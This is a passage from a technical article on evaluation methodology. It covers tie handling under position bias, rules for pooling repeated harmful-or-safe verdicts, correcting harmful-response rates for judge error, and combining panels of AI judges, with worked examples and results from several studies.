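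Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the baseline. A Qwen2.5-32B judge compared answers to 500 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. It received each pair in both orders and could return a tie. Huang and Galatolo counted a win only if the same model won in both orders, and recorded inconsistent verdicts as ties. The last four columns below apply the four formulas to their counts, treating all ties as flips.

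| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Strict | Half-tie | Discard | Win-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-ZODPO | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 34.6% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 71.4% |
| FO-DPO | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% | 26.6% | 54.1% | 59.1% | 81.6% |

CA-ZODPO leads by 8.0 points on the strict rate, and FO-DPO leads by 10.2 points on the win-tie rate. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, both leads would pass a standard significance test, but FO-DPO's 1.1-point lead on the half-tie rate would not.

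The judge also compared the two methods directly. CA-ZODPO won 34.2% of those pairs and lost 33.0%, a difference of six prompts out of 500. So the strict and win-tie rates appear to clearly favor opposite methods, even though the two were practically level in the direct comparison.

FO-DPO's many ties may mean that it changed the baseline's answers less, but the ranking by half-tie rate changed with a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. CA-ZODPO then had the higher half-tie rate, 53.9% to 52.3%, while FO-DPO still had the higher win-tie rate.

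### When the judge can call a tie

If the judge must always pick a winner, the tie rule with half credit and the averaging rule give the same score. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, a method that wins in both orders averages 1, one that loses in both averages 0, and one whose verdict flips averages 0.5. A method that wins w pairs in both orders and has f flips therefore totals w + f/2 under either rule.

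The rules can give different results when the judge is also allowed to call a tie. A third option is to average the two verdicts and round the result to a win, tie or loss, as Yorke did with a five-point scale.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Tie rule | Averaging rule | Average, then round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win and win | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win and tie | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Win and loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
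| Tie and tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss and tie | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss and loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a method wins in both orders on 40 of 100 prompts and loses in both on 30. On another 20 it wins once and ties once, and on the last 10 it loses once and ties once. Its score is 55% under the tie rule, 57.5% under the averaging rule and 60% with rounding.

A win in one order and a tie in the other give some evidence for the winner, which the tie rule discards. In the margin model, suppose the judge calls a tie whenever its margin is within c of zero. The margin in the method's favor is q + b in one order and q - b in the other, where q is the judge's real preference and b is its bias. If the method wins in one order and ties in the other, one margin is above c and the other is at least -c. Their sum, 2q, is therefore positive, so the judge prefers the method.

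Random noise weakens the argument for giving full credit to a pair with a win in one order and a tie in the other, since a small fluctuation can turn a tie into a win. Yorke found that giving full credit also makes the outcome slightly less repeatable. The averaging rule is a compromise, because one changed verdict moves the pair's score by only a quarter or half a point.

The tie rule and averaging differ more when verdicts are graded. On a scale from -2 to 2, a judge might strongly prefer the method in one order (2) and slightly prefer its rival in the other (-1). The tie rule records a tie, while the average is 0.5 in the method's favor. If b is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the unrounded margins are 0.8 and -0.2, and their average equals q. Averaging graded verdicts can therefore cancel position bias and keep the judge's preference.

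This only works well if the steps of the scale are about equal in size. If a judge uses "strongly" for any difference, a few emphatic verdicts can outweigh many mild ones. Bias also doesn't fully cancel for very strong preferences, because it can't push a verdict past the end of the scale.

### Two methods head to head

The choice of rule matters less when two methods are compared directly. The half-tie and discard rates each exceed 50% exactly when w is greater than l, so they always give the same leader. The strict and win-tie rates also give that leader, provided the evaluator compares the two methods' rates with each other rather than with 50%.

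The half-tie and discard rates also lead to nearly the same significance test. For the discard rate, the usual test statistic is

z = (w - l) ÷ √(w + l)

For the half-tie rate, using the observed spread of the scores 1, 0.5 and 0, it is

z = (w - l) ÷ √(w + l - (w - l)²/n)

The extra term is small unless one method is far ahead. With 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 flips, z is 2.58 for the discard rate and 2.67 for the half-tie rate, so both are significant at the 1% level. But the leader's discard rate is 66.7%, while its half-tie rate is 60%, its strict rate is 40% and its win-tie rate is 80%. A reader who compared 66.7% from one paper with 60% from another could easily mistake the effect of the scoring rule for a difference in quality.

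Using the wrong formula can remove this near-equivalence. If an evaluator treats 60% as 60 wins and 40 losses among 100 two-way verdicts, z falls to 2.0 because the calculation doesn't account for half-point scores varying less than wins and losses.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tested three ways of handling ties in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. The study included pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes. Ties made up 11.4% of votes for a typical pair, but 21.1% for a typical pair in which neither model won more than 60% of the non-tied votes. Like verdicts that change with answer order, these ties are concentrated where the models are close, although a tie is a person's own choice rather than a contradiction between two orders.

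Lee scored ties in three ways: dropping them, counting them as half a vote for each model, or counting them all against one model chosen in advance. The margin in the table is how far the win rate is from 50% for a closely matched pair of models (the 10th percentile of margins).

| Handling of ties | Margin | Votes needed to detect it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
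| Half a vote each | 10.5 points | 300 |
| All against one model | 9.3 points | 385 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports a margin of 8.2 points with ties dropped, rather than 13.3, so the contrast between the rows is more informative than the values. Lee concludes that dropping ties gives the most optimistic picture of how easily a study can detect a difference, and defends the choice as a best case. Votes for one side contain more information per vote about the direction of a difference than a mixture that includes ties.

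However, the rise from 186 to 300 votes probably overstates how many extra votes are needed when ties are kept. The increase matches the result of putting the smaller margin into a formula for two-way votes, which doesn't account for the smaller spread of half-vote scores. The drop in margin from 13.3 to 10.5 implies about 21% ties. At that rate, collecting 186 untied votes would take about 235 votes in total, roughly the same number that a test designed for half votes would need. Dropping ties makes the required sample look smaller partly because the count excludes tied votes that the evaluator still has to collect.

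### Agreement with human labels

Another test of a rule is whether it brings verdicts closer to human ones. Soumik (2026), a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five AI judges. The methods included asking the judge to reason step by step, giving it a scoring rubric, taking a majority vote over three calls at different temperatures, and swapping the answer order and applying the tie rule.

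Soumik used 400 human-labeled pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and 200 from LLMBar. People labeled some of the MT-Bench pairs as ties. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, first for a single call and then for the tie rule with the same basic instructions.

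| Judge | MT-Bench, single call | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, single call | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |

On MT-Bench, the tie rule helped every judge a little. Only Gemini Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On LLMBar, the rule hurt every judge, and the losses for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after the correction. Soumik's text gives the LLMBar losses as 3 to 13 points, but the paper's table shows losses of 1.5 to 11.1. Llama lost 13 points under a different strategy, which combined the tie rule with different instructions.

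Soumik's scoring makes a loss on LLMBar almost inevitable, because no LLMBar item has "tie" as its correct label and every tie therefore counts as an error. When only one of the two orders gives the right verdict, the tie rule turns a correct original verdict into an error and leaves a wrong one as an error. If ties earned half credit and the judge always picked a winner, the score would equal the average accuracy of the two orders. The LLMBar result is a good reason not to use the tie rule when someone needs a decision on each pair, but it is only weak evidence against half credit in a win rate.

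For some judges, better instructions raised agreement more than the tie rule did. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its agreement from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar, with a single call per pair. With step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and the tie rule together, agreement on MT-Bench reached 69.5%. Ties also fell to 12.5%, from 32.8% under the tie rule alone, because the judge contradicted itself less often. When fewer verdicts flip, the choice of rule can affect a win rate less.

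The combination gave Gemini Flash the best result of any setup on MT-Bench, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, but it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. An evaluator would therefore need to test a strategy on the judge and the kind of prompts in question before relying on it.

Swapping the answers also leaves other biases in place. Soumik showed the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. Gemini Pro chose the formatted version more often than the plain one, by 76 percentage points. A judge with that preference will choose the formatted answer in both orders, and all four formulas will count it as a full win.

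### Rules in use in alignment papers

Recent alignment papers, including Huang and Galatolo's, describe several of these rules in their methods. These papers are examples and don't show how common each rule is.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with ten different reward models, which score answers during training, and compared each trained model with a common baseline. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and they discarded the pairs with inconsistent verdicts. Their formula divides wins by the number of remaining comparisons, which seems to leave agreed ties in the denominator. On that reading, 40 wins, 20 losses, 10 agreed ties and 30 inconsistent verdicts give a win rate of 40 ÷ 70, or 57%. Excluding the ties as well gives 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Two papers that both discard inconsistent verdicts can therefore report different win rates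 from the same data.

In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests. To check whether the model stayed helpful, they had a judge compare its answers with fixed reference answers on ordinary instructions, and counted each tie as half a win. But the judge saw each pair in only one order, which alternated from prompt to prompt, so the only ties in the score are those the judge declared. A pair whose verdict would have changed with the order counts as a win or a loss.

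*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) does not allow ties. Its method generates answers in short blocks and checks each block with a reward model. GPT-4o compared these answers with the unmodified model's answers to 300 prompts and was instructed to choose the less harmful one. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, ran the comparison three times and averaged the win rates. The results table calls these figures "Win-Tie" rates, which wrongly suggests that they include credit for ties, but the stated formula is wins divided by wins plus losses.

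Forced choice needs only one call per pair, and with a random order it gives the half-tie rate on average. But when a pair flips because of position bias, the winner depends on which answer happens to come first, which adds noise. If 60 of 300 prompts would flip, the number of wins among them has a standard deviation of √60 ÷ 2, or about 3.9 prompts, which is 1.3 percentage points. Averaging three independent shuffles reduces that to about 0.7 points. Two calls in opposite orders would remove this source of noise completely with fewer calls than three shuffles, and would also show how many pairs flipped.

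Publishing the counts of wins, losses, flips and agreed ties would let readers apply any of these rules themselves. Huang and Galatolo's table is detailed enough to recalculate their results, but it combines flips with ties that the judge called in both orders. Bounds calculated from the combined figure are wider than necessary, because a flip could hide a preference for either method, while an agreed tie is a consistent verdict that the answers are equally good.

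## Pooling repeated harmful-or-safe verdicts

When repeated pointwise calls return both "harmful" and "safe" for the same answer, an evaluator has to turn the verdicts into one score for that answer, then combine the scores into a harmful-response rate for each method.

### Five pooling rules

Suppose one judge grades an answer k times and calls it harmful h times. Let p be the probability that a single call on that answer returns "harmful". The evaluator can choose among five rules:

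| Rule | Score for the answer | Expected score | What the rate estimates when k is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | h ÷ k | p | Average p over all answers |
| Majority | 1 if h is more than k/2, otherwise 0 | Chance that h exceeds k/2 | Share of answers with p above 0.5 |
| Any-harmful | 1 if h is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1 - (1 - p)^k | Share of answers the judge ever calls harmful |
| Unanimous-harmful | 1 if h = k, otherwise 0 | p^k | Share of answers the judge always calls harmful |
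| Discard | 1 if h = k, 0 if h = 0, otherwise dropped | p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 - p)^k) | Harmful share of the answers on which the judge never wavers |

With a single call, all five rules give the same rate. As the number of calls, k, grows, only the mean keeps the same expected value. Two papers that use any-harmful with different numbers of calls therefore report different quantities, even if the judge and the answers are identical.

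The rules can also rank two methods differently. Under method X, the judge calls each answer harmful with probability 0.3. Under method Y, it calls the same quarter of the answers harmful every time, and only those.

| Rule | X, 3 calls | X, 5 calls | X, 11 calls | Y, any number of calls | Safer with 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Y |
| Majority | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | X |
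| Any-harmful | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.25 | Y |
| Unanimous-harmful | 0.03 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | X |
| Discard | 0.07 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | X |

Y's rate never changes because all the calls on each of its answers agree. X's answers each have p = 0.3, so more calls push its majority rate toward 0, because p is below 0.5, and its any-harmful rate toward 1, because p is above 0. Real methods usually have many stable answers and some uncertain ones, so the rules will normally disagree less than they do here.

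The right ranking depends on why the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on X's answers. If 30% of the answers really are harmful and the judge can't tell which, the mean is correct. If all of them are safe and the judge wrongly flags them on 30% of calls, the majority rule comes closer to the truth. If all of them are mildly harmful and the judge misses the harm on 70% of calls, the any-harmful rule comes closer. The verdicts look the same in all three cases, so we can distinguish the cases only by using a more reliable source, such as human labels.

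### Comparing methods and holding back a release

The mean is usually the best default for comparing methods, because it uses every verdict and doesn't depend on k. Repeating calls makes it more precise. On 100 answers with one call each, X's measured rate would fall below Y's 25% by chance about 11% of the time. Five calls per answer would cut that to under 1%.

New prompts are often a better use of the same budget, though, because they also reduce the uncertainty from testing a limited set. With 100 answers, the standard error of Y's rate is 4.3 percentage points however often the evaluator repeats the calls. Judging 500 answers once each would lower it to 1.9 points.

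A developer deciding whether to hold back a release has a different problem, because a missed harm may cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 400 answers are harmful, and each call catches a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags a safe one with probability 0.05. If errors on different calls are independent, the expected results are:

| Rule | Harmful answers caught, of 10 | Safe answers flagged, of 390 |
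|---|---|---|
| One call | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| Majority of five | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| At least two of five | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Any of five | 10.0 | 88.2 |
| All of five | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The any-harmful rule misses the fewest harmful answers, but here it adds many false alarms for each extra miss it prevents. Compared with the majority rule, flagging an answer after two harmful verdicts is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from two verdicts to one is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,200 times as bad. Flagging after one verdict could still be reasonable if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss could contribute to a serious attack.

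The independence assumption favors the majority rule. If the judge flags a particular harmful answer on only 5% of calls, a majority vote over five calls will almost never flag it, while the any-harmful rule will flag it 23% of the time.

Unanimous-harmful suits decisions where a false accusation is the worse mistake, such as automatically closing a user's account. Discarding split verdicts can help when collecting clear examples to train a classifier, but it is a poor way to compare methods because, with five calls, it would drop 83% of X's answers and none of Y's.

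### How many calls a stable majority needs

The closer a judge's verdicts are to an even split, the more calls it takes for the majority to match its usual verdict at least 95% of the time. If 10% of calls go against the usual verdict, three calls are enough. If 30% do, it takes about 15 calls. At 40% it takes about 65, and at 45% about 270.

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the questions and had a flip rate above 20% on eight. Yagubyan then drew smaller random samples of the verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

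| Questions | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The study's abstract gives 11 calls as the average needed for a 95% match, then 15 calls as the requirement for hard questions, but in the study's results 15 calls reach only 90%. On the hardest questions, an evaluator would do better to report how the verdicts split than to keep making calls until the majority is stable.

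These numbers may not carry over to harmful-or-safe verdicts. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and the evaluation shuffled their order between calls, so some of the disagreement probably came from position bias. A match also means only that the judge repeated its usual verdict, which can be wrong.

When the same judges rated single answers from 1 to 10, their scores were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across repeated ratings of an answer. GPT-4.1-mini's average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.36 on average. With that much noise, distinguishing a 0.36-point gap from chance would take about 22 ratings of each answer.

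### The mean and the mode of the judge's probabilities

A judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it returns one. If it assigns 0.3 to "harmful" and 0.7 to "safe", then at temperature zero it will return "safe", the most probable verdict (the mode), on nearly every call. If the provider reveals the probabilities, an evaluator can instead use the mean, which is 0.3 when "harmful" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, without repeating the call.

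*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two approaches on answer pairs where people had marked the better answer. A judge earned one point for favoring the better answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and dataset. The table shows the accuracy of both approaches on safety questions when judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

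| Judge | Mode, score only | Mean, score only | Mode, reasoning first | Mean, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 73.4% | 76.6% | 65.9% | 65.7% |

The mean helped all four judges when they returned only a score, but it helped only GPT-4o when they reasoned first. A judge that has written an argument for one score tends to put nearly all its probability on that score, so the mean and the mode are close together. The probabilities then describe the judge's confidence after one piece of reasoning. An evaluator would still need repeated calls to find out how often new reasoning leads to a different verdict.

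Most of the mode's disadvantage comes from ties. Across the whole RewardBench dataset, which includes the safety questions, GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of pairs and Llama's for 35%. On those pairs, the mean earned 72% of the points with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, while the mode earned the 50% given for a tie.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cautious rule similar to any-harmful, which gives an answer a low score if the judge puts even a 1% probability on a score that low. When the judges did not reason first, this rule was less accurate on RewardBench than the mean, scoring 84.3% against 88.0% for GPT-4o and 76.0% against 79.3% for Llama. Lowering the mean according to how far the judge's probabilities spread below it did slightly better than the mean alone, at 88.4% and 79.9%. Some caution therefore helped a little in ranking answers, but relying on the worst plausible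 score lost useful information.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Repeated calls can show what a judge usually thinks of an answer, but they can't show whether it is right. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it calls harmful, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it calls safe. Together they determine the measured harmful-response rate:

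measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 - specificity) × (1 - true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity - 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, using human labels on a sample of answers to estimate the two error rates. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and calls 12% of answers harmful, the corrected rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%. Calling the judge a thousand times per answer would leave the measured average at 12%. Pooling calls with a majority or any-harmful rule changes the sensitivity and specificity, so the evaluator must estimate both from verdicts pooled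 in the same way.

The direction of the error depends on how common harm is. This judge overstates any true rate below 33% and understates any rate above it. Different judges can also err in opposite directions on the same answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labeled answers. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it flagged about 17% more answers than people did. General chat models prompted to grade the same answers flagged fewer than people did.

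The correction becomes unreliable when harmful answers are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. The judge, GPT-5.4, had a specificity of 0.968, so it would label 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. If the measured rate is below 3.2%, the corrected rate is negative, and the study sets it to zero. The specificity estimate came from 94 human-labeled pairs, on which the judge made three errors. That result is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. With that much uncertainty, an evaluator couldn't tell a model with a 2% harmful-response rate from one with 4%.

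*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that, without human labels, a measured rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate of harmful answers, because a judge that misses every failure also reports zero. If human labels showed that the judge catches a fifth of harmful answers, zero flags on 400 answers would limit the true rate to about 3.7%, with 95% confidence.

### When a judge makes different errors on each method

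If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every method, correcting for its errors can't change the methods' ranking. It only widens the gaps, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Rankings can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between methods.

Suppose method A trains a model to explain why a request is dangerous, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for harmful advice. Method B trains the model to write short answers. The judge rarely flags safe ones as harmful, but it misses more of the harmful ones than it does with method A.

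| | Method A | Method B | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 8.0% | 12.0% | A |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 | |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.98 | |
| Measured rate | 16.4% | 11.4% | B |
| Corrected with average error rates | 13.2% | 6.8% | B |
| Corrected with each method's own error rates | 8.0% | 12.0% | A |

B leads by 5.0 points on the raw verdicts. Correcting both methods with the average sensitivity and specificity widens this false lead to 6.4 points. Only correcting each method with its own sensitivity and specificity gives the right order.

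Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same pattern in real data when Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology exam questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from incorrect ones.

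Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of each model's answers. The method measures how far the judge's average is from theirs on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's average on all answers. Fiedler used a version that relies less on the judge when its verdicts are uninformative. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still too large.

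These questions had definite right answers, so the effect may differ in size for safety. But *Know Thy Judge* found that changing the style of an answer could shift a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24. Safety training often changes how a model writes as well as what it is willing to say, so evaluators have good reason to check the judge separately on each method's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A small difference in J does not make a close comparison reliable. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with the judge having the same J for both models, yet shared correction still gave one model a clear lead when their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart.

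### An audit against 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on the kind of answers they grade in jailbreak studies. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and collected answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. The StrongREJECT judge first screened the answers, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful. They rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rechecked 90 labels from outside contractors and agreed with 95% of them.

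Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. The study counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a stricter definition would have made the share even smaller.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half safe, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help much. A judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random safe one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

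These results don't mean that the judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use, because people labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. That sample left out most of the plain refusals that judges grade easily. A judge that was right on all of 900 plain refusals and on half of 100 difficult answers would be 95% accurate overall. But comparisons of attacks and defenses can depend on the difficult answers.

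The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. Several rates fell sharply, and in one comparison the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack generated many answers to each request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any of them. This is the any-harmful rule applied to different answers instead of repeated verdicts on the same answer, and false alarms build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 100 independent safe answers 63% of the time.

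Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. The full relationship is:

true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ sensitivity

When the measured rate is 50% and precision is 22%, the audit's corrected rate is 11%. If the judge also catches only 80% of harmful answers, the true rate is 13.8%. The audit couldn't estimate that sensitivity because nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT had marked safe, so its corrected rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

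Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 95% when half the answers are harmful but only 49% when 5% are. An evaluator who used the audit's 22% for a different set of answers could make the results worse.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting for a judge's errors requires human labels, and collecting them can take up much of the labor the judge saves. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Comparing two methods whose rates differ by a few points would take many more.

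Correcting for the judge's errors can give a less precise estimate of the gap between two methods than ignoring the judge. Suppose the judge grades 400 answers from each of methods A and B in the earlier example, and people label 100 harmful and 100 safe answers from each to estimate the judge's error rates. The corrected gap then has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 4 points. If people instead labeled 200 random answers per method and the evaluator ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 3.0 points.

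Better estimators can do more with a judge's verdicts, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that there is a limit. They considered every unbiased way of combining a random sample of human labels with any number of judge verdicts. The judge can stretch the human labels by at most a factor of

1 ÷ (1 - ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor therefore at most two, whenever the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers but on no more than the share of answers that are safe. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can't replace more than half the human labels.

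This condition is easy to meet in safety testing. If 95% of a model's answers are safe, a judge that agrees with people on 93% of all the answers is less accurate than a rule that calls every answer safe.

In the example, the judge agrees with people on 90% of method A's answers, and 92% of the method's answers are safe, so the limit applies and the factor is about 1.5. For method B, agreement is 96% and only 88% of answers are safe, so the factor can exceed two and is about 2.8. With the same 200 random labels per method and unlimited verdicts, the best estimator would reduce the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to about 2.1. That is a useful gain, but the evaluator would still need several hundred more labels to establish a 4-point difference.

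Dorner and colleagues found in experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers that the best possible factor was often well below two. With two-way verdicts like harmful-or-safe, it exceeded two only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of a single verdict raised the factor, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded. The limit can also be higher when judging is much easier than answering, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized judge.

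A judge can agree with people on most answers and still rank two methods in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on 95% of each method's answers, its errors could raise one method's measured harmful rate by 5 points and lower the other's by 5. That level of agreement therefore guarantees the right order only when the true rates differ by more than 10 points.

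## Combining several different judges

Running the same judge again can't correct a mistake it makes every time, but a different model may not make that mistake. Evaluators therefore often combine the verdicts of a panel, in which several different models grade the same answers. If the judges err on different answers, the ones that are right can outvote the one that is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

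The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet set out the case for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct answer. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong makes it no more likely that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as an odd-sized panel grows.

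With nine judges that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five judges are. The chance that exactly i of them are right is

C(9, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(9 - i)

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of nine. For i from 5 to 9 this gives 17.15%, 26.68%, 26.68%, 15.56% and 4.04%, so the majority is right 90.1% of the time. Three such judges would reach 78.4% and five would reach 83.7%.

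When each judge is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. Nine independent judges that each catch 40% of a subtle kind of harmful answer will catch only 27% by majority vote. Judges can have this weakness and still have high overall accuracy if such answers are rare.

### How shared errors reduce the gain

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are straightforward and the other 25 contain a trap, such as dangerous instructions phrased as a warning. Nine judges are each right on 85% of the straightforward answers and 25% of the traps, so each is 70% accurate overall. Within each kind of answer, their errors are independent. The majority is then right on 99.4% of the straightforward answers but only 4.9% of the traps. Its overall accuracy is 75.8%, compared with 90.1% if each judge had a 70% chance of being right on every answer, with independent errors. Adding more judges won't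 help, because a very large panel would get every straightforward answer right and every trap wrong, for an accuracy of 75%.

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In this example it is 0.32. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, turns the average correlation r among k judges into an effective number of independent votes:

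effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k - 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation (r) of 0.32 have 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.32), or about 2.5, effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise this above 1 ÷ r, which is about 3.1 here.

The effective number describes how much the panel's average error rate would vary by chance, but it doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. If the nine judges all returned one shared verdict on a random 32% of answers and voted independently on the rest, they would also have 2.5 effective votes, but their majority would be right 83.7% of the time.

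### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two answers. Each item in the first three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

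| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat all three voting methods on three datasets and was within half a point of the best voting method on MNLI. But an evaluator can't just use that judge, because identifying it takes human labels and the best judge varies by dataset. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench.

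Accuracy-weighted voting gives each judge a weight equal to its accuracy on a sample of human-labeled items. It had almost no effect here. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so any five judges outweighed the other four, and the weights could only break ties.

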